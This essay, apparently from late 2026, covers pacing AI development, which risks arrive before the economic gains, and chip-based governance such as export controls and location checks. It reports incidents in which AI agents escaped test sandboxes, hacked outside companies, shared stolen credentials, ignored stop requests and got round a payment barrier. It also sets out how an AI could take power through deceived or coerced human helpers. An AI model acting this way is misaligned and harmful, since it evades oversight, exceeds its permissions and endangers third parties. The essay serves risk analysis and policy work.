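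The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the figure is slightly higher.

The figure is so small because Anthropic stopped one stage of the work and continued the rest. Its researchers can still test ideas and improve existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they learn in the meantime. They mainly lose six weeks of help from a better model. If that help would have made research 6% faster, they lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The 6% is only an illustration, but it shows how little a single late model matters when the previous one is nearly as good.

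Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with the forecast, because a lab can lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late without having much effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

Other ways of slowing down have a larger effect in the same group's models. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive under a similar rule. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that a lab can spend on making AI more capable.

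| Measure | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
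| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates all come from one group's models, so the ranking is more reliable than the number of days. A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies to each new model, so each one starts helping to build the next one later. The total delay is still not very long, because researchers keep using the last model they were allowed to use.

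A cap on compute has a larger effect because it also limits experiments. In Larsen and Dean's example, a lab spends 64% of its compute on capability research, so capping that share at 15% would cut research compute to less than a quarter of its previous level. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, the cap would roughly halve the speed of progress if labour stayed the same. Progress would slow further if the lab also had less compute for running AI researchers, or if labour and compute were harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes.

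### When catching up cancels the delay

Nearly every way of slowing AI leaves an overhang, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A limit on pretraining leaves better algorithms unused, and a rival could steal them. A cap on research compute leaves chips that the lab can move back to research later, and a waiting period leaves capable models unused. The overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before it. If the limits stay in force, or governments lift them gradually, there may never be a sudden speed-up.

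But it also matters when the extra time comes. Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months away, and a lab pauses for 12 months. Afterwards, the overhang lets it do the remaining 24 months of work in 15. Dangerous AI arrives after 27 months, three months later than it would have without the pause. People have gained 12 months with today's models, but they have lost nine of the 24 months in which they could have studied more advanced ones.

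Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives a reason to think that the later months are more valuable. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn much more from them, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock note that his own proposals wouldn't provide that much time. Lifland thinks even two years would be too short and that making the risk very small would take many years.

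A delay can also leave people exposed to a half-understood system for longer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a model of a lab that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Slowing capability research gives safety research more time before each new capability arrives, but it lengthens the risky period at each capability level. In the main simulation, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. Of the rules Gan tested that also slow capability research, the best lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

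In Gan's model, most of the benefit comes from the safety work, and the delay adds little. This result depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. But it suggests that Anthropic's transfer of 100 people could matter more than its six-week delay.

A lab that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. This matters less if the rivals depend on the leader. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese labs too, because the Chinese labs would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. An industry-wide shortage mostly avoids the problem, because every lab has to wait.

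### Adopting a technology that may prove disastrous

The arguments so far concern delays in developing AI, but delays can also occur when firms adopt it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. If it does, sectors that use it suffer damage in proportion to its power, and some of them can't switch back. The paper gives the example of schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after teachers found that they harmed learning.

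In the model, no news is good news. The probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes's rule, the probability falls to about 13% after ten quiet years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. A sector that waits gives up some output, but it can decide later with better information. It should adopt the technology when

gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (loss if it can't switch back)

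*μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the chance that such a disaster strikes in a given year, and *η* is the chance of being unable to switch back. At the start, their product is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. After 40 years without a disaster, it is below 0.1%, so even sectors with much to lose can take the risk. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later.

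Acemoglu and Lensman work through two cases, in which damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and the old technology improves 2% a year. Their formula gives roughly these dates:

| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

The more powerful technology takes longer to spread through the whole economy, for two reasons. It does more damage if it goes wrong, and fast growth puts most of the benefits in the distant future, so society loses relatively little by waiting a few more years.

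The dates are a poor guide for policy. The second reason is so strong in the faster case because people in the model discount the future at 4% a year, barely more than the 3.8% growth rate, so they lose little by waiting, even for decades. Some of the early delay also occurs because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, not because of learning. The more general result, that irreversible harm is a reason to adopt gradually, doesn't depend on these numbers.

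In the model, private firms adopt AI too early because they ignore part of the damage to everyone else. The wrong sectors may also adopt it first. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for a social media company even if it is disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on AI slows adoption in every sector, but it can't make the safest sectors adopt first if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring AI from the sectors where it could do the most harm until it has a good record, and letting the others use it. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation.

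A chip shortage works much like a uniform tax on AI. It makes AI more expensive for everyone, and the chips go to whoever will pay the most, whether or not the buyer's use is safe.

### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity by their own account, that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the best speed of adoption depends heavily on this assumption, which Gans calls "lab learning". It fits drugs and building materials, which people can test before selling, better than it fits AI whose harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless at first and change behaviour only after millions of people have used it.

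In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. Suppose AI brings benefits of $1 billion a year if everyone uses it, and there is a 35% chance that it also does $3 billion of damage a year. The expected result in the first year is a loss of $50 million (1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05 billion), so a cautious regulator might wait. But if nobody uses the technology, nobody can find out whether it does the damage, and the regulator will face the same choice next year.

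If everyone uses the technology for a year, the regulator learns for certain whether it is harmful. When adoption is reversible, there is a 65% chance that the technology is harmless and earns $1 billion in the second year, and otherwise people stop using it. The trial's expected gain over both years, ignoring interest, is $600 million. When adoption is irreversible, there is also a 35% chance of being stuck with a net loss of $2 billion in the second year, so the trial has an expected loss of $100 million. Even then, a trial in half the economy has an expected gain of $100 million, because it has an even chance of detecting any harm and commits only half as many users.

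Learning through use is a reason to adopt reversible technologies faster. If a technology is irreversible, learning through use makes optimists adopt it more cautiously and can lead pessimists to try it a little. Gans also finds that a society better at repairing harm has less need to discover it early.

Gans is right about ordinary harms, such as cheating in schools, but learning through use is a bad way to find out about catastrophic ones. If the possible damage in the example were $300 billion a year instead of $3 billion, even a reversible trial would not be worth the risk. But small accidents are sometimes informative about large ones. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and did very little economic damage. Developers learned about a serious danger by running the agents while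 the agents were still too weak to do much harm.

### Which shortages of 2026 help

A shortage is most likely to make AI safer when researchers already have capable models and use the delay to study them. It also helps if the missing input arrives gradually and every developer has to wait for it.

The shortage of memory chips comes closest to meeting these conditions. Every leading lab faces it, and extra supply should arrive gradually, so a sudden jump is unlikely. Other chip parts probably won't pile up much either, because nobody profits from making processors without memory. Better algorithms will shorten the delay, but labs can use most of them immediately on their existing chips, so the improvements won't all take effect at once when the memory arrives. The main drawback is that a shortage may leave safety researchers with fewer chips unless labs reserve some for them.

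Slow grid connections did less for safety in 2026, because the richest companies mostly found ways around them. A company that expects power soon also has good reason to keep buying chips, which creates an overhang. Local bans on large data centres would last longer and might discourage companies from ordering chips for those places, but developers can often build elsewhere.

The shortage of capable robots will probably last longest, and it keeps AI dependent on human workers. AI software is improving while robot hardware lags behind, and a manufacturer could update the software on every robot it has sold within days. With so few humanoids in use, even a large software improvement would add little to what AI can do physically. It would add much more if companies had already built tens of millions of robots that were waiting for software good enough to make them useful. A shortage of robots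 is therefore safer than a shortage of software to control them.

Laboratory work already has an overhang in the form of a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Most of it is harmless, because scientists can clear it only as fast as they can run experiments. Would-be attackers' lack of hands-on skill also delays them, and governments are using some of that time to tighten DNA screening. Cheap automated laboratories could suddenly end that delay if they open to customers before anyone requires them to screen orders.

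## Why dangerous uses can come before the economic gains

The shortages that hold back AI's economic benefits may hinder attacks much less. Jones, whose weak-link model predicts decades of gradual growth, argues that the same weak links could speed up the risks. Large economic gains require automating nearly every task in a chain, but an attacker can stop the whole chain by disrupting one task. Jones gives the examples of criminals using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

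In a June interview that McDowell (2026) published, Jones says he realised that weak links delay the benefits of AI but not the harm. He is probably more worried now than a year ago. He used to find the slow growth in his simulations reassuring, because if weak links delayed the upheaval in jobs by 20 or 30 years, they might also delay an AI-designed virus. A summary of his work from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance makes this hopeful argument and lists existential risk among the problems that humanity may have time to solve.

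### Twenty links

Suppose a product takes 20 steps to make, and AI has a 95% chance of being able to automate each one. If the chances are independent, the chance that it can automate all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Now suppose an attacker with AI has only a 5% chance of being able to break each step. If these chances are also independent, the chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, which is higher than the firm's chance of automating the whole product.

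In the weak-link model, losing most of a hard-to-replace input can lower output by much more than a large increase in that input would raise it. Suppose an input accounts for 5% of spending and has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI makes ten times as much of it available, output rises by about 5%. If an attack removes nine-tenths of it, output falls by 31%. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase raises output by 23%, while the attack lowers it by only 7%. So anyone who expects slow growth because inputs are hard to replace should also expect attacks on those inputs to do serious damage. The elasticity is probably even lower in a sudden attack, because firms have no time to find substitutes.

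### Where the simple argument breaks down

The links aren't really independent. In the extreme case, where a single obstacle decides the outcome for all 20, AI has a 95% chance of automating everything and the attacker has a 5% chance of breaking something, so the asymmetry disappears. Real chains fall between independence and this extreme, and AI that carries skills from one task to another moves them towards the extreme. If 20 firms run the same software, an attacker is less likely to find a way into at least one of them, but any way in probably works on the rest.

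Defenders can also add backups. If every link has an independent backup with the same 5% chance of failing, the attacker's chance of stopping the chain drops from 64% to about 5%. If the backup fails half the time when the main system fails, perhaps because the two share software, the chance is still 40%. A second copy of the same system therefore gives much less protection than a different system, such as paper records or a manual switch.

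The loss also depends on how long the damage lasts. A 31% fall in output removes about 1.2% of a year's output if engineers restore the input in two weeks, and 31% if they need a year. In August, the chair of the Financial Stability Board urged governments to make sure they can restore critical parts of the financial system (Brownell 2026, *AI-enabled hacks could wreak havoc on the financial system, international watchdog warns*).

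The most important objection is that an attack also has many steps that must all succeed. If an attack takes ten steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it works only 11% of the time. But an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much the attacker loses when an attempt fails and whether anybody notices the failure.

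| Harm | Needs besides a model and compute | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | An internet connection and a vulnerable target | Very little, unless somebody notices |
| Fraud and persuasion | People to contact, and often a way to collect money | Very little |
| Biological attack | A laboratory, materials and skilled hands | Weeks or months of work |
| Autonomous weapons | Drones or vehicles, munitions and replacements | Often the weapon itself |
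| An AI seizing power | Safe servers, and people or robots to keep them running | Possibly everything, if people react |

### The intrusions of 2026

Computer intrusion needs the fewest inputs, and in 2026 AI systems broke into real computer systems without a person directing them. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on hacking exercises in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents with separate tasks used a shared file system to exchange messages, divide up the work and pass on stolen credentials.

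The agents mainly used compute. They spent a substantial amount of it just finding a way to the internet, according to an earlier account by OpenAI (2026). They also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198.

Anthropic then searched its records and eventually found four incidents, all from tests in which someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic reports that in each incident, a single copy of Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, were enough in the first three. The two victims the company had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

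One of these attacks shows how a model can get around a missing input. Claude needed an online account, and one of the things required to register cost money. It tried several ways to get the money and failed, then found a free service that made the payment unnecessary. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems before the hosting website removed the software about an hour later.

The incidents are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it. The models were running without the usual safeguards and had been told to break into something. Anthropic's later search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. But a criminal would also tell a model to break into something, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon.

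None of these attacks stopped a bank or a power station, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. Jones thinks AI that can do anything the best software engineer can do at a computer is either here or less than five years away, and he worries about the electricity grid and the banks. Shutting these down would probably take more steps, because an attacker has to get from an office network to critical equipment and then do damage that engineers can't quickly undo. The incidents make the initial break-in much easier to believe, but they are weak evidence about the later steps.

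Defenders have AI as well, and Hugging Face used open-source models to work out what had happened. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that attackers still have the advantage because a defender has to cover everything. Defenders also have to wait while engineers test each software fix before releasing it, which SiliconANGLE points out has traditionally taken a lot of manual work. If AI finds flaws faster than banks can test the fixes, the number of unfixed flaws will grow, at least until AI speeds up the testing too.

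### Fraud, biology and weapons

Fraud needs little more than intrusion does. A model can write the messages and imitate a voice, but the victim has to believe them, and the criminal has to move the money before a bank blocks the payment. Speakers at an event that Brando and Falajiki describe for the New York Fed named fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people) as one of the most immediate risks for financial firms. Political persuasion doesn't need a payment, but it does need people's attention and trust. These are harder to get in large amounts than messages, so easily produced messages don't automatically change many minds.

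A biological attack takes more steps, and a lack of laboratory skill still stops many beginners. Jones expects most AI-designed viruses to fail, but suggests that an attacker could ask for a hundred designs. The extra designs help less than they seem to, because design is the easy step and every attempt still requires laboratory work. But a single success could be dangerous, because the virus would spread without the attacker building anything more.

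Jones compares this risk to nuclear weapons, which have been manageable partly because very few people can launch them. If each of the world's eight billion people had a button that could cause a catastrophe, and a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it in a given year, about eight people a year would press it. The need for materials and laboratory skill limits how many people could cause such a catastrophe, and AI increases that number to the extent that it replaces the skill.

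Autonomous weapons require physical production, but not an automated economy. An army that already owns thousands of drones mostly needs better software, so governments can have such weapons long before robots transform industry. A small group, by contrast, would have to buy or build the drones and replace the ones it lost. The need for drones therefore limits private attackers much more than it limits states.

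### An AI that still needs people

An AI trying to wipe out humanity would need the most inputs. Michael Vermeer of the RAND think tank lists four requirements in Scientific American. The AI would need to aim to cause extinction, gain control of key physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running without people afterwards. Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four was missing.

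In this case the attacker faces the weak-link problem. An AI that could carry on without people would need robots to run its power stations, chip factories and mines, which means automating much of the economy. So Jones's asymmetry largely disappears for this harm. But an AI that didn't care about surviving, or misjudged how much it still needed people, could act earlier.

Ajeya Cotra calls AI systems that have reached this point "self-sufficient". In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines them as systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In a debate with Timothy B. Lee, she guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. Lee adds that much of what these people know isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind,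 the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

Taking power is much easier than killing everyone. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after a bombing that killed about 1,150 people, or 0.01% of the population. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that could then occupy their cities. An AI without robots would need soldiers and police who were willing to do that for it.

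An AI system might be able to find human allies. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems could earn money online and recruit people by deceiving them, threatening them or promising them good treatment later. A human ally could rent servers and buy property, and the authorities would see only an ordinary business. The essay estimates that the compute used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, so the AI would have enough copies to do its office work.

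People might also build what the AI needs without being tricked into it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed, imagines governments and companies converting car factories to make robots, with AI directing human workers until there are enough robots. They would do this because the first country with a robot economy would gain a huge economic and military advantage.

The 2026 incidents offer a little evidence of how well current models could do any of this. Claude couldn't raise the money for one small purchase. OpenAI's agents organised themselves, and when one hesitated over attacking an outside company, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. But they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. A takeover would require months of secrecy and coordination, far beyond anything in these cases, though newer models may already be better at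 it.

The need for human labour is a strong barrier to an open war but a weak one to a takeover that looks like normal business, because the protection depends on workers seeing what is happening and refusing together. Tens of millions of people already keep AI running for ordinary wages, and very few of them know what the models are doing. If an AI quietly gained control of the companies that employ them, most would have no reason to stop work. An open attack would give the same people a reason to shut down the power stations.

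The barrier also weakens as the number of necessary people falls. Cotra thinks that once only thousands or hundreds are needed, an AI could rely on a few coerced or willing people. Lee doubts the number will fall that low before robots can do everything, because the remaining jobs are so scattered. But he accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who willingly followed its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them.

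### The likely order

AI-enabled intrusion and fraud come first, and both already happen on a small scale. An intrusion that does serious economic damage could plausibly follow within a few years, because the attacker's main inputs are getting cheaper while banks and utilities still test many of their fixes by hand.

Biological attacks probably come next, carried out by trained biologists with AI's help or through automated laboratories. But far fewer people want to cause mass death than want to steal money, so the first attack could come long after it becomes possible. States will have autonomous weapons before private groups do, and perhaps before anyone uses AI to make a dangerous organism.

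The timing of an AI takeover that relies on human helpers is the hardest to predict. It needs little new hardware, so the timing depends mostly on how soon AI can plan and keep secrets over long periods, and on whether any AI has a reason to try. It could come before a serious biological attack. Human extinction caused by an AI that aims to survive should come last, because the AI would first need robots and factories to keep running without people.

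The first and last places in this order are fairly secure, since they rest on physical requirements or on events that have already happened. The order in the middle is closer to a guess. How long the dangers precede the gains also depends on how fast the economy grows. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, people are less than 20% richer in 2060 than they would be on the old trend, which leaves decades for every danger but the last to arrive before the gains. If Bayesian Investor is right that growth will reach 30% a year by 2040, the robots would arrive much sooner, and most of that gap would disappear.

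## Which inputs let governments and companies control AI

A government can sometimes prevent a harm by restricting a single input that the harm requires. Such an input is a control point. It has to be scarce, and regulators have to be able to detect, count and withhold it. It also helps if very few companies make it.

An input is much easier to control when it has few suppliers. Suppose each supplier independently refuses a dangerous order 95% of the time, and a rejected buyer tries the next one. The chance that all of them refuse is 86% with three suppliers but 8% with 50.

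### When bans have worked

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews nearly twenty attempts by governments to restrict technologies. Bans tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people wanted it, or when a single body made and enforced the decision. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply in places that were hard to monitor, when they had strong reasons to want it, or when many regulators and developers had a say.

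Governments have partly succeeded in controlling nuclear weapons. They couldn't keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict the rare materials and complicated engineering that a bomb also requires. Bans on human cloning have held mainly because almost nobody wants it. In the 1990s, the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and failed because computer code crosses borders easily.

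A 2006 American law on online gambling is a close parallel to regulating AI through its inputs. The law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, rather than outlawing the gambling itself. Some people got around it, but no large market aimed at Americans developed.

By these standards, AI chips should be partly controllable. Chip factories are very expensive and a large cluster of chips is hard to hide, but demand is strong and no single government can set the rules for every country that makes or uses them. Sandberg's cases are only examples, so they can't show how often bans succeed. But none of the bans completely prevented what it prohibited, which suggests that controls on chips should be judged by how much they delay or reduce harm.

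### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the first full case for regulating AI through compute. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 MW, so it needs a large building, a power connection and permits. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. A chip can do only one customer's work at a time, and its owner can cut that customer off. At several stages of the supply chain, from lithography machines to chip design, one company has most or all of the market.

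No other input has all of these advantages. Once researchers publish an algorithm, anyone can copy it. Skilled people are hard to count or compare, and governments in free countries rightly can't stop them from thinking or changing jobs. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy without the owner losing it.

The most useful time to regulate is before a model exists, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place or a few, while running a copy may take only a few dozen. Sastry and colleagues accept that this leaves a gap, since some specialised models need little compute and could still be dangerous. A small model trained only on biological data might be an example.

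### Export controls and reporting rules

The bluntest way to regulate AI through chips is to keep certain buyers from getting them. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It still allows exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

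Stricter rules were close to becoming law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching rules. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where their chips go.

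Reporting thresholds are a milder form of control. In October 2023 an American executive order required developers to notify the government before very large training runs (above 10²⁶ operations for most models), to report large computing clusters and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act still presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

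As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability while staying under a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below both thresholds. Regulators can lower the number, but then they have to examine a growing number of ordinary developers.

Most developers rent their chips, so cloud companies would have to do some of the reporting. Sastry and colleagues suggest that these companies verify who their large customers are and report very large computing jobs. A regulator could then require a safety audit before a customer got more compute. These checks are more precise than an export ban because they can distinguish between users of the same data centre.

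### Inspections and chips that report their location

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a buyer registered 10,000 chips and has secretly resold 500. An inspector who checks 60 serial numbers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. But a buyer that knows the inspection date can cheat by borrowing chips from another site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March mentions only "periodic" audits and doesn't require them to be unannounced. Rehman isn't a lawyer, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors already make surprise visits to prevent this kind of cheating.

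Inspectors can find out where chips are more easily than what they are being used for. A data centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips are running, but from outside, training a dangerous model looks much like training a harmless one. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to verify the type of work without exposing trade secrets, but these need more research.

Chips could also report their own location. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, about a study of five kinds of location check. Feldgoise and two colleagues concluded that only physical inspection and ping-based checks were secure, accurate, verifiable and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, ping-based checks always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection.

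In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it, whereas a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer in Singapore could answer for it. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, so the check can confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't locate a missing one.

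The chip industry has given mixed accounts of whether chip tracking would work. In March, its American trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November, Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Some form of tracking is therefore clearly feasible, but it is much less certain whether it can withstand a determined smuggler.

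The Chip Security Act wouldn't help immediately, because the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism. The department could also choose audits instead of pings. The wording Rehman quotes applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would probably do little about chips already in China.

Chips could eventually limit how they are used, as well as report their location. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip that needs a regularly renewed digital licence and slows down or stops when the licence expires. Another design would let a chip communicate quickly only with a fixed set of others, so that a buyer couldn't join thousands of them into a training cluster. Sastry and colleagues called such mechanisms highly speculative in 2024, and none of the three bills depends on them.

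### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate that Tavenner cites. If these were on average about as powerful as an H100, they made up roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is enough for one or two of the largest supercomputers, which could keep a Chinese lab competitive but not give China an AI industry the size of America's.

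The estimate is very uncertain because investigators have uncovered only a little over ten schemes so far and don't know how many they missed. For example, if they had found 50,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 100,000 if they had missed half and 500,000 if they had missed 90%. But nobody seriously disputes that smuggling is large. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had followed the rules (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

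A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them can divert it. In one case, smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The American agency that enforces export controls has very few resources to trace diverted chips, so tracking chips' locations could help it a lot in deciding where to investigate.

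A Chinese company can also use American chips without smuggling them, by renting them abroad. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check wouldn't detect this, because the chips are where they should be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a firm with ties to China. The AI Overwatch Act tries to close this gap, but enforcing it would depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers really are.

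### Whether export controls backfire

Some critics think export controls hurt the country that imposes them. Chinese companies that can't buy American chips have more reason to develop their own, and American firms lose revenue that could pay for research. If China eventually makes enough good chips, the United States loses this means of control. China's government also objects that new US chip restrictions threaten global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

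Recent chip sales to China partly test the claim that export controls backfire by driving China to make its own chips. If that claim is right, relaxing the controls should weaken the drive. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that the decision to sell H200s helped Chinese companies train leading models in the short term but didn't appear to be changing China's push for its own chips. So the United States gave up some of its advantage and got little in return. Critics of the controls could still be partly right, because the original controls may have started a push that later sales can't reverse. That would be a reason to regret imposing the controls in 2022, but it wouldn't be a good reason to relax them now.

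Chinese chipmakers' dependence on foreign machines matters more than their determination. If the MATCH Act stops them from buying and servicing these machines, they will have trouble making advanced chips in large numbers, however much money they have. If allied countries refuse to take part, Chinese factories could keep buying and servicing them.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, and that people will get around any single point of control. The evidence on smuggling and remote access supports this, but a control that only raises costs can still gain time. Chatham House expects export controls to remain a key tool, as one layer among several.

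### How capabilities spread once a model exists

Control through chips weakens fastest for capabilities that somebody has already reached. The lowest of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimates for developers who are catching up is that the compute needed to match a capability falls 16-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10,000 chips to train in a reasonable time would take about 40 chips two years later, too few for any export control to keep out of a country.

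Part of that fall comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose a company buys a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens. It pays $20,000 for answers that reflect billions of dollars of research. The stronger model's owner can close suspicious accounts, but a buyer can spread its requests over thousands of accounts. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed federal guidance on preventing this, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

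Distillation is probably just one of several reasons Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, because Chinese labs also have many skilled researchers and a large number of chips. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, but an American official told Reuters in November that Washington considers it the main reason.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned numbers, spread capabilities further because anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The developer can't withdraw a model after people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Users still need chips, though, so a criminal with 30 chips can run a few copies of a large model but not a million.

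How soon a capability becomes freely available depends on how much compute open-weight developers have. If the compute needed to match a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, and the best open-weight developer has a tenth of the leader's training compute, it lags the leader by seven to ten months. If it has a thirtieth, the lag is 10 to 15 months. This roughly fits December 2026, when the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best public ones. Leading labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so a reasonable estimate of the full lag is 8 to 15 months.

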